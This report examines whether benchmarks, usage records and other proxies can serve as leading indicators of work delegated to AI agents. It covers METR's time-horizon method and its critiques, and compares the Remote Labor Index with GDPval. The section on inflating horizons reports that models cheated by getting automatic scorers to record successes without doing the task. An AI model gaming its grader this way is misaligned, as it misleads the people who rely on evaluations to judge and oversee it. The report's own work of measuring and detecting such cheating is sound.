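# Leading indicators of AI agent autonomy in the economy and how reliable they are

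## What counts as delegated work, and what makes an indicator a leading one

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, such as by running code, sending messages or making purchases. It usually takes many steps towards a goal that a person has set. Most current agents run on large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots. How much work people and firms delegate to agents matters for jobs and productivity, and also for safety, because an agent's mistakes can spread further when nobody is watching it. No one measures the amount of delegated work directly, so economists, AI companies and governments rely on proxies such as test scores, records of how customers use AI products, surveys, spending, job advertisements and accident reports. They hope that some of these are leading indicators, meaning that they change before the amount of delegated work does and so give some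 warning.

### Agents, delegation and autonomy

Researchers have not agreed on what an agent is, as Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) notes. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines agents by their use of tools, partly because tool calls can be counted.

Delegation means handing an agent a piece of work instead of doing it oneself. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, defines it as also including a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability. That requirement is sensible for a system under design, but it is hard to count because a log can show that a task went to an agent but not who would answer for the result.

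Autonomy is how much an agent decides and does without a person approving or correcting each step. Someone can delegate a whole task and still approve every step, so delegating more work doesn't always mean giving the agent more autonomy. Autonomy can also vary independently of capability. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a choice that developers make, and sorts agents by the role left to the user. An *operator* does the planning and calls on the agent for help. A *collaborator* shares the work and can take over at any point. A *consultant* gives advice while the agent leads. An *approver* hears from the agent only when it is stuck or about to do something risky. The paper placed the coding agent Devin at this level in mid-2025. An *observer* can read the logs and press an emergency stop.

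Design only partly determines how autonomous an agent is, though. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, stops for approval before each action by default, but the user can turn that off. The model also sometimes stops to ask a question when it could have continued. Because the product, the user and the model all affect the agent's autonomy, Anthropic describes autonomy as a characteristic of a deployment, not a fixed property of a model. Anthropic's *trustworthy agents* further divides the product side into the software that runs the model, the tools the model can use and the environment it works in. A new default setting can therefore change an agent's autonomy overnight, while a stronger model may not change it at all.

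Autonomy can also be measured from an agent's source code, without running the agent or studying its users. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) does this for ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for assembling agents, and scores each as lower, middle or higher on five attributes. Two concern impact: which actions the agent can take, and whether it runs in a sealed-off container or directly on the user's machine. The other three concern oversight: whether exchanges between agents have a set end, how often a person is involved, and what that person can see. Much of the scoring depends on single settings. For instance, AutoGen's parameter for human input can be set to "always", "terminate" or "never", and "never" earns the highest autonomy score. Seven of the ten applications received the highest score for that attribute. Eight received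 the highest score for actions because they let the agent run arbitrary code.

Three raters agreed reasonably well, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64 (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would give), but the figure fell to 0.30 on actions. Cihon and colleagues raise a deeper problem with the human-in-the-loop score. It is unclear whether an agent that asks for approval after every mouse click is less autonomous than one that asks only after trying several searches. The code may also have one agent interact with the user while many sub-agents work behind it with no human input. Code inspection is cheap and safe, and researchers can do it before a product has any customers. Because it doesn't observe anyone using the product, it can measure what developers permit an agent to do but not how much work people delegate to it.

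### A share of what?

Suppose a team has 1,000 tasks in a month. A skilled person would take six minutes on each of 900 tasks and five hours on each of the other 100, so the short tasks add up to 90 hours and the long ones to 500. If the team hands every short task to an agent, it has delegated 90% of its tasks but about 15% of its hours. Handing over only 18 of the long tasks would delegate the same 90 hours but under 2% of the tasks.

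If someone spends two minutes checking each short task, that takes up 30 of the 90 hours saved, and the team frees about 10% of its time. Weighting the hours by pay would give another figure if higher-paid people do the long tasks.

The essay *Plotting the Tasks Users Delegate to AI is Key for Product Planning* separates five aspects of AI use: how many people use it, how often, for what share of their tasks, for which kinds of task, and with what "posture", which runs from avoidance through supervision to full delegation. A published figure usually measures one of these, but readers can easily mistake it for a measure of another. If 60% of firms say they use agents, that figure measures adoption, and agents could still be doing 1% of the work hours.

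### From capability to economic effect

Delegated work usually reaches the wider economy by stages, and different indicators register different ones.

| Stage | Indicators that register it |
|---|---|
| Capability: an agent can do the task | Task-length benchmarks, which estimate the longest tasks a model can manage; tests on real work |
| Trial use: people try it out | Business surveys; spending; counts of tokens, the units of text that models process |
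| Supervised delegation: people hand over real tasks and check the work | AI providers' usage records; AI companies' figures on their own agents |
| Unsupervised delegation: people stop checking | The same records and figures, where they show approvals and interruptions |
| Economic effect: firms hire differently or produce more | Job postings; employment and output statistics |

Code inspection belongs between the first two rows. Incident reports have no row because they can appear at any stage. An agent can delete the wrong files on the day someone first tries it, or years later. Spending and token counts keep rising through the later stages, but they don't show which stage a customer has reached.

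The gaps between stages can be long. The essay on delegation gives online shopping as a parallel. The first secure purchase took place in 1994, and by 2000 only 22% of Americans had bought anything online. People also don't all go through the stages in order. The same essay observes that a novice building a toy application delegates nearly everything, perhaps because he couldn't check the code anyway, so it recommends watching what experts delegate. Job postings might also fall before any delegation has happened, if an employer freezes hiring because it *expects* agents to do the work.

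An indicator is therefore leading only relative to a particular outcome, and a claim that it leads is incomplete without that outcome. Usage records, for example, lag behind capability but may change before hiring does.

### Leading, coincident and lagging indicators

The vocabulary of leading indicators comes from research on business cycles, the alternation of expansion and recession. In the late summer of 1937, as the American recovery from the Depression collapsed, Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau asked the private National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) which statistics would best show when the recession was ending. Wesley Mitchell and Arthur Burns had a list ready in six weeks, as Moore (1983) recounts in *The Forty-second Anniversary of the Leading Indicators*.

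*Cyclical Indicators* (Zarnowitz, 1992) defines leading indicators as those that tend to reach their peaks and troughs before the economy as a whole does. Coincident indicators reach theirs at roughly the same time as the economy, and lagging indicators reach theirs afterwards. New orders and building permits lead because an order comes before the production that fills it. Employment is roughly coincident, and consumer debt lags. Leading series move early, but they are noisy because they respond strongly to short random disturbances as well as to the cycle.

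The simplest check on a claimed lead is to correlate the target $Y$ with the indicator $X$ at different delays:

$$r(k) = \mathrm{corr}(X_{t-k},\, Y_t), \qquad k = 0, 1, 2, \dots \text{ months}$$

If $r(k)$ is highest at $k = 6$, then $X$ has tended to move six months ahead of $Y$. But two series that both climb steadily will correlate strongly at every delay, so growth rates or turning points make a better test than levels. That test is harder to apply to AI, where many series have done little except climb.

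A correlation found by searching through hundreds of series may also be luck. Moore therefore insisted on testing with new data, preferably data from after the method was devised. In 1950 he had drawn up a list of indicators from records ending in 1938, and he later checked it against the twelve turning points between 1948 and 1975. At peaks, 89% of the timing comparisons for the leading group were in fact leads, against 80% in the earlier record. At troughs the figure was 71%, against 81%. The ordering held up well, but the group's average lead ranged from 6 to 21 months across the six peaks, so the indicators could not show how soon a peak would come.

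Statistical agencies revise their figures, and the revised data can also make an indicator look more useful than it was at the time. Diebold and Rudebusch found in 1991, as McGuckin and Ozyildirim (2004) relate, that the US leading index did well on revised data but failed to improve forecasts in real-time tests. Heij, van Dijk and Groenen (2009) got a better result for industrial production. For a broader index of current activity, however, simple models that extrapolate from the index's own past were not significantly less accurate than models using the leading indicators. A good test of an AI indicator is whether it improves on a forecast that simply extends the past trend.

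The remaining check is to count false alarms, meaning signals that no event follows. These are hard to count. Some slowdowns turn into recessions and others fade, and Zarnowitz notes that the two are particularly hard to tell apart at the time. A forecaster who hasn't fixed in advance what counts as a signal, and how long to wait for the event, can claim that almost any false alarm was just early.

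### The recession signal of 2022 to 2024

The Conference Board, an American business research organisation, publishes a well-known descendant of the NBER lists. Its Leading Economic Index combines ten series, including factory hours, new orders, building permits, stock prices and the gap between long and short interest rates. According to its *About the Leading Economic Index and the Coincident Economic Index*, the index leads turning points in the economy by around seven months. As a rule of thumb, the index signals a recession when most of its components are weakening and it has fallen by more than 4.4% over six months.

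In December 2022, *Leading Economic Indicators and the Oncoming Recession* (Ozyildirim, 2022) gave The Conference Board's projection that a recession would begin around the end of that year or early in 2023, but none did. In January 2024, The Conference Board's *LEI for the U.S. Inched Down in December* still reported a risk of recession, with the contraction now expected in the second and third quarters of 2024. The organisation dropped the forecast a month later. The leading index had fallen again, but six of its ten components had contributed positively over the past half-year, so the rule no longer signalled a recession. Yardeni QuickTakes pointed out in *misleading indicators still misleading* that the coincident index had meanwhile reached another record high.

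Part of the explanation is probably that four of the ten components describe manufacturing, while most of the economy is services. Thirty years earlier, Zarnowitz wrote that as services grow, industrial production can turn down without promptly pulling the rest of the economy into recession. The timing of industrial production had already changed once. It lagged at most business-cycle peaks between 1920 and 1937 and led at most of them between 1948 and 1981. In June 2023 the data firm Haver Analytics noted that 40% of the series in the index of the 1980s and 1990s were no longer in it, so part of the index's track record came from a different set of series.

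There is much less evidence to support a claim that an AI indicator leads, because the data cover a few years and include few turning points, and the products change every few months.

### Four tests

The same tests apply to every indicator of delegated work. *Lead time* is how far ahead of delegation the indicator moves, and how steady that interval is. *Validity* is whether the indicator moves because delegation has changed. Validity often fails because of a composition effect, in which an average changes because different people or things are being counted. For example, if a million cautious beginners join a product, the average user looks more cautious even though no individual has changed.

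*Coverage* concerns who and what the measure leaves out, such as rival companies' products or jobs outside software. It also includes the denominator, the total used to turn a count into a rate. For example, fifty accidents would be alarming in a thousand agent hours but not in a billion.

*Resistance to gaming* matters more here than it did for business cycles. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being reliable once people gain by raising it. Hardly anyone would lengthen the factory workweek to improve a leading index, but AI companies publish many of the figures on their own products, and a high figure may please investors. Employers can create the same pressure by rewarding staff for using AI. The team with 1,000 tasks could raise its delegated share from 90% to nearly 95% by splitting each short task in two, without giving the agent any more work.

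### Why there is no official series to check against

Recession forecasters at least have an agreed record of when recessions happened. Zarnowitz explains that no single adequate measure of aggregate activity exists over a long period, so the NBER dates a recession by the point where the turns in several coincident series cluster. Its dating committee still uses such a set, including payroll employment, industrial production, income and sales. Each series directly measures some part of economic activity, though they can diverge. Econbrowser's *Business Cycle Indicators for October* (2026) shows output growing at an annual rate of 4.2% in the third quarter of 2026, with a persistent gap between output and the labour-market measures.

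Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026) wrote in *The Agentic Economy* that a causal study would need harmonised data on delegated tasks, model errors and human overrides, and that such data are not yet available globally. They used investment, adoption surveys, robot installations, electricity use and labour-market projections instead.

Disagreement over definitions is one obstacle. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and metrics, includes two autonomy scales that use the same words in opposite order. The scale from Morris and colleagues (2023) labels the AI's role, which is consultant at level 2 and collaborator at level 3. The scale from Feng and colleagues labels the user's role, which is collaborator at level 2 and consultant at level 3. If a firm reported "level 3" agents, they would be equal partners on the first scale but would take the initiative on the second.

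Delegated work is also hard to observe. Much agent work reaches a provider through its API, the interface that software uses to send requests to a model. Anthropic has no reliable way to join separate API requests into one session of work, and a person may review the result somewhere the company cannot see. Employers could see more, but they have little reason to record it. Payslips document human work, while delegated work appears as part of a line on a software bill, which can shrink even as the work grows if prices fall. A statistical office would also have to decide whether to count tasks, hours or pay, and the same team's figure could be 90% or 15% depending on that choice.

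For now, any test of whether an indicator leads compares one proxy with another. When benchmark scores seem to run a year ahead of adoption, adoption is measured by survey answers or a provider's logs. The gap can arise as easily from a survey that records adoption late as from a benchmark that rises early.

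## Task-length benchmarks

The best-known measure of what agents can do comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI models. METR estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed the measure because ordinary benchmark scores are hard to relate to the real world. A rise from 60% to 70% on a test shows that a model has improved, but not what extra work it could take on. Time horizons are expressed in hours of labour, a unit that employers already use.

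The resulting chart has attracted attention well beyond researchers. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), the *New York Times* compared it to Moore's law, the long-running doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

### How METR builds a time horizon

METR starts with tasks that a computer can score automatically, and the suite behind most of its 2026 figures has 228 of them. Sixty-six are very short, such as a factual question about a programming language that takes a person a few seconds. Another 157 come from HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity problems, and five come from RE-Bench, a set of longer AI research problems. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes some of the harder tasks. Speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, by rewriting parts of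 it for a graphics chip, takes a programmer about eight hours. The longest tasks, such as repairing the control software of a four-wheeled robot, take about 30 hours.

METR then pays skilled people to do the tasks and times them. These people have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the model. METR combines the times of successful attempts with a geometric mean, which gives a very slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the task counts as four hours long, not five. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR has no usable human time for 29% of the tasks and uses an expert's estimate instead.

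METR then connects each model to a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and returns their results. After adjusting the set-up on a small practice set, METR runs the model six times on every task, with limits on time and tokens. Software and human reviewers then check the runs for cheating. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the whole process takes one to two weeks or more.

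The last step is to fit a curve for each model that relates its chance of success to the length of the task:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-\beta\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big)}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs for the task and $p$ is the model's chance of completing it. METR fits $h$ and $\beta$ to the observed successes and failures. When $t = h$, the exponent is zero and $p$ is one half, so $h$ is the 50% horizon. The slope $\beta$ determines how quickly $p$ falls as tasks get longer. METR also gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar problems, so that twenty variants of one puzzle don't dominate the result.

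The same curve gives the horizon at any other success rate:

$$t_p = h \cdot 2^{-\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 27 hours and, for illustration, a $\beta$ of 0.6. For 80% success, $\ln(0.8/0.2)$ is about 1.39, and dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31. This is the number of times the task length must be halved, so the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, or 5.4 hours. At 98% success, the formula gives a horizon of 18 minutes. Real slopes can be shallower. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of little more than one hour.

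METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time.

A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the task, though people often take it to mean that an agent can work alone for two hours. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance of success on a particular task can be far from even. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the data, where 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures. If the runs were independent, about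 60% would be. More runs of the same task therefore add little information, and METR needs more tasks to get a better estimate.

### From one hour to 27

When METR published its first time-horizon chart in March 2025, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour. Horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

In January 2026 METR released version 1.1 of its benchmark, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR's estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while its estimates for the two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Lower estimates for older models and higher ones for newer models shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, so part of the apparent speed-up came from a change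 in the test.

The two versions also share 155 tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) cautions that they aren't independent replications, so their broad agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

METR replaced much of this in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year ($2^{12/3.6} \approx 10$). Public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On the coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

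| Version | Tasks | Doubling time | Longest 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 170 | About 7 months since 2019 | About 1 hour |
| 1.1, January 2026 | 228 | 4.3 months since 2023; 2.9 months since 2024 | About 5 hours at release; about 12 by March |
| November 2026 | New and harder tasks added | 3.6 months | Up to 27 hours |

The figures in the third column depend on the year the trend line starts, so they don't establish steady acceleration. Version 1.1 gives a doubling time of 4.3 months if the line starts in 2023 and 2.9 months if it starts in 2024, and the November figure lies between them. Two people can disagree about whether progress is speeding up simply because they chose different start years.

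The November update also includes tasks that need judgement, on which models did worse. In one exercise, models designed new tests for AI systems, but METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, but the 27-hour figure doesn't apply to those tasks.

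A likely reason is how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever earned a reward, so the method works best where a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* looked for acceleration on several measures and found it on three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. METR's chart also relies on checkable tasks.

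### Why a few long tasks matter so much

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs some tasks that the model mostly solves and some longer ones that it mostly fails. By early 2026, METR was running short of tasks that the best models fail. It estimated this length at about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from a little over 5 hours to 66 hours. The upper end is more than twice the length of the longest task in the suite.

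*I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by a METR employee, shows that few tasks were hard enough to limit the estimate of Opus 4.6's time horizon. It counts 19 software engineering tasks that would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably.

METR calculates the interval by bootstrapping. A program repeatedly draws a new set of tasks at random from the existing ones, leaving some out and repeating others, and refits the curve each time. Some draws include hardly any of the long tasks that Opus 4.6 failed, and the curve then doesn't cross 50% until far beyond the data. Other draws include several of those failures, which lowers the crossing point to a few hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed an early estimate of 14.5 hours to about eight or 20.

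More long tasks would narrow the uncertainty, as version 1.1 showed. With about twice as many long tasks as the old suite, it cut the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks, because timing people on them is expensive. Lee points out that METR pays at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more, and many programmers would have to quit their jobs to take part. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two specialists on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours and easily cost more than a million dollars.

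In May 2026, METR added a notice to its chart saying that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite at the time. A 27-hour result would have exceeded that limit, so the November update needed harder tasks.

### Checks on the curve and the clock

The choice of curve also affects the result. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), Alexander Barry changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, and the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its record had improved. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make the whole curve shallower, which moves the point where it crosses 50% to longer tasks. Other reasonable curves that Barry tried lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to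 100%. METR had already found a mistake in its software, which until 3 March 2026 included a penalty that flattened the curves. Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

The figures for how long tasks take humans are uncertain too. Barry estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The largest values in a noisy list are more likely to be overestimates, so the suite's longest tasks are probably a bit shorter than METR thinks. One correction for this lowers the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though Barry couldn't rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

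Counting failed human attempts has the opposite effect and raises time horizons. METR discards these attempts because, in its experience, people often fail for reasons unrelated to the task's length. But if someone gives up after six hours, that is some evidence that the task takes longer than that. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) counted the failures and found that horizons rose by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler also tested a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people, which moved horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation.

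It makes sense that the doubling time is so much more stable than the horizons. If every horizon is too long by the same factor $c$, then

$$\log_2(c\,h) = \log_2 c + \log_2 h$$

and the whole line moves up or down without changing its slope. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings. At one doubling every 3.6 months, it changes the date on which models reach a given horizon by a little over four months. That is a small error for someone asking how fast agents are improving, but a large one for a manager who wants to know whether a model can do a day's work or half a week's.

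The argument fails if the error grows with the length of the task. METR might, for example, have given the hardest tasks to its fastest people. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this with the public data and asked METR for more data. Tom Cunningham, at METR, has similarly pointed out that if its staff misjudge the length of the long, untimed tasks, they could also misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025.

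Nguyen and Fithian questioned something more basic, which is whether a doubling of human time always makes a task harder by the same amount. METR's formula assumes that it does. They replaced the straight-line relationship with a spline, a flexible curve that the data can bend, and refitted the results for all 228 tasks and 26 models:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta\, f(\log_2 t)$$

In this equation $\alpha$ is the model's ability, and $f$ converts human time into difficulty for a model. The fitted $f$ is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person 25 minutes is hardly more difficult for a model than one that takes 3 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore required a much smaller gain in ability than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical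 on METR's chart.

Nguyen and Fithian checked whether the spline was just following noise by fitting it on some families of tasks and testing its predictions on the others. Both their statistical models beat the straight-line version on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the gain came from AI models of the GPT-4 era, whose horizons were between 2 and 15 minutes. The methods give nearly the same results for the strongest AI models, so the correction affects estimates for 2023 and 2024 more than estimates of recent progress.

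They also calculated a simple ability score for each model, not expressed in units of time. After rescaling, the score matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.996$), and more closely than the horizons they had recalculated themselves. One might still want to keep the units of time, since they made the chart useful.

That reply is partly convincing, but the close match suggests that the chart is better for ranking models and tracking how fast they improve than for measuring how many hours of work they can do.

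Nguyen and Fithian warn that $f$ could become flat or steep again for tasks beyond 30 hours, and that a straight-line fit wouldn't show this. The measured time horizon also depends on which tasks the tester picks. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applied METR's method to a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems and got about 38 hours for Opus 4.6, three times METR's figure. It found a doubling time of 4.8 months, fairly close to METR's 4.3 months since 2023.

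### How developers can inflate a horizon

*How to game the METR plot*, published in December 2025 by a writer using the name shash42, argues against METR's chart. During 2025 the leading models had horizons of between one and four hours, and METR's original suite had only 14 tasks in that range. The published description of HCAST gives the subject of each task, and many of those in the range are cybersecurity contests or machine-learning exercises. A developer that wanted its model to have a longer horizon could buy or generate training data on those subjects.

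The essay doesn't accuse any company of doing this, but it warns that companies already train heavily on coding and security for their own reasons, so METR is measuring the skills they work hardest on. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results illustrate how much the mix of subjects matters. The model succeeded on about 60% of the tasks that were one to two hours long but on none of the six that were two to four hours long. Most of those six were security contests, and shash42 suspects that Anthropic had avoided training the model on hacking.

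The essay also argued that the logistic curve produces the exponential trend almost automatically. A METR employee replied that other curves give the same trend, and that it appears because METR's tasks are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale of length and models' raw scores rise at a steady rate. Shash42 accepted that the curve hardly mattered, but still saw the match between the subjects of METR's tasks and the companies' priorities as a serious problem.

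Another commenter thought the reply left a puzzle. Opus 4.5 scored about 75% overall, against 70% for GPT-5 and 66% for OpenAI's o3, yet its horizon on METR's scale was twice that of GPT-5 and three times that of o3. A small gain in score from targeted training would likewise produce a large gain in horizon.

Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original paper, largely accepts the point about training in METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026). Developers can train models on any task that a computer can grade, so a test that doesn't overstate real-world performance would have to be more realistic than the training tasks they build themselves, which Kwa says is hard.

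For software work, I think this objection matters less than it first appears.

Customers want agents that can code, so training aimed at coding can raise both the time horizon and the amount of work people delegate. The time horizon becomes misleading when someone applies it to accounting or nursing.

A few tasks can also raise a model's horizon without anyone intending it. When Barry left out the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the suite, most models' horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but that of Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop came from leaving out RE-Bench. On one RE-Bench task, Opus 4.5 had failed every time and Opus 4.6 succeeded every time, and on three others the success rate rose from 50% or less to at least 86%. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model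 had memorised them. Barry suspects that Opus 4.6 is just very good at optimisation problems, in which case strength in one narrow area added almost five hours to its horizon.

Models can also cheat by getting the automatic scorer to record a success without doing the task as intended. When METR evaluated GPT-5, it used AI to review the model's reasoning and detected many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). METR flags suspicious runs, has several people check them and rescores them where necessary. In version 1.1, it also removed or repaired tasks that were easy to cheat on. Any cheating that the reviewers miss still counts as a success, and would distort the estimate most on the longest tasks, where one result can move it by hours.

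### What the horizon leads

A longer horizon should come before more delegation, since customers can't hand work to a model that can't do it. But the published figure doesn't always come first, because METR releases an estimate only once the model is public, and the measurement takes time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in December, but METR didn't add them to its chart until early February 2026, when customers had been able to use them for about two months. Staff at the companies that build the models may have had them for longer. METR also skips some releases, so a flat stretch on the chart could mean that METR hasn't measured the latest model.

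The horizon is no guide to which tasks people should delegate, either. Suppose a task takes a person $t$ hours, an agent succeeds with probability $p$, and it takes $v$ hours to write the request and check the result. If the check catches every failure and the person then does the work himself, delegation saves time on average whenever

$$v < p\,t$$

Delegating a 27-hour task with a 50% chance of success saves time if requesting and checking the work takes less than 13.5 hours. With the illustrative slope of 0.6, an agent has a 35% chance of completing a task twice as long, and delegating that task still saves time if requesting and checking takes less than 19 hours. Where checking is easy, people may sensibly delegate tasks much longer than the horizon.

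Where checking is hard, users may have to limit agents to tasks far shorter than the measured horizon. Kwa notes that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, which in the same illustration means tasks of 18 minutes. Nobody can measure horizons at 99% with present data, because that would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of length, with fewer than 1% of them faulty. Kwa adds that doubling the horizon doesn't double automation. An agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each failure will take a person longer to sort out. To turn a horizon into hours saved, researchers would need to know how long people spend prompting, waiting and checking, which they could get from screen recordings or detailed logs but not from a benchmark.

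METR's tasks are also more self-contained than most jobs, with clear instructions and no colleagues to consult. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to work that a new hire or freelancer with little background could do in two hours. Someone who already knows the project would often be faster. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons measured on work inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter than those extrapolated from METR's chart.

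The gap is even larger outside software. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating a computer by sight, and Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. For some work, the measure may not apply. When METR tried its method on video understanding, the time people needed barely predicted whether a model would succeed. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark built from paid freelance software jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. Price should be a fair proxy for hours, and Kwa writes that he still doesn't know why there was no correlation.

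## How far test scores carry over to real work

Some researchers test agents on work that people have already been paid to do, instead of artificial tasks. They give the agent the instructions and files that the professional had, and human judges compare the two results. These tasks are closer to delegation than METR's because somebody wanted the work done.

### The Remote Labor Index

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects from freelancers. Each consists of a brief, any files the client supplied and the freelancer's finished work. The projects included an animated advertisement, plans for a house, a small video game and an interactive chart. They took freelancers a median of 11.5 hours and an average of nearly 29, and the median cost was $200.

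For each project, three human evaluators compare the agent's files with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

In October 2025 the best agent, a general-purpose product called Manus, scored 2.5%. Agents often handed in corrupt or incomplete files, or a few seconds of video when the client had asked for minutes. They did best at audio editing, simple images, written reports and charts. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's launch post for Claude Fable 5.2 reported 41.3% for that model and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

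A rise from 2.5% to 41.3% is hard to explain as a quirk of scoring. Most of the projects are private, which makes them difficult to train on, and a person has to look at the result. But 41.3% is the best model's score. Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5, which scores half that, for most coding and office tasks, so many customers are probably delegating to an agent that scores well below the best one.

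The index also counts every project equally, whatever its price. In 2025, Manus passed 2.5% of the projects but earned only about $1,700 of a possible $144,000, or 1.2%, because the projects it passed were cheaper than average.

The selection of projects also affects how far the scores carry over to real work. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that needs conversation with the client, such as tutoring, and work done in a team, such as project management. They also needed a finished human version for comparison, so the index includes only projects that a freelancer completed from the brief. Real clients sometimes change their minds partway through a project, or send a brief that can't be understood without calling them.

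For the projects it does cover, a 41% success rate could already justify delegating a lot of work. By the rule in the previous section, handing over an 11.5-hour project saves time if writing the request and checking the result together take less than about 4.7 hours. Watching a two-minute animation takes much less time than that, but checking the plans for a house might not, at least for a client who isn't an architect.

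### GDPval

Models score much higher on OpenAI's test of the same kind, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Others in the same occupation then compare the model's version with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and pick the better one or declare a tie.

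GPT-5 won or tied about 39% of these comparisons in 2025. On the Remote Labor Index, the same model's automation rate was 1.7%.

Both tests use real work and human judges, so the difference must come from which work they include and what they ask the judges. GDPval's tasks mostly end in a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides, which language models produce easily. The Remote Labor Index includes a lot of video, audio and three-dimensional design, where the agent must operate specialised software and notice errors such as a door missing from one view of a building. GDPval's judges also say which of two pieces of work they prefer, and a well-presented document can win even if it still needs corrections.

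OpenAI's later launch posts reported GDPval scores of 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. A score of 50% would put a model roughly level with the professionals, and by March the benchmark had little room left to show improvement. Patwardhan and colleagues had described progress as roughly linear, whereas METR's trend is exponential, but a percentage can't grow exponentially for long.

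Each GDPval task comes with its context already written down, and the model gets one attempt with no chance to ask a question, so 83% is not the share of those occupations' work that firms could hand over. When Patwardhan and colleagues gave GPT-5 shorter prompts that left it to work out more of the context, it did worse. They also had experts grade how bad GPT-5's losing answers were. Most were usable or merely weak, but about 3% were catastrophic, a category that includes a wrong diagnosis and advice to commit fraud. An employer deciding whether to stop checking an agent's work will care more about that 3% than about the win rate.

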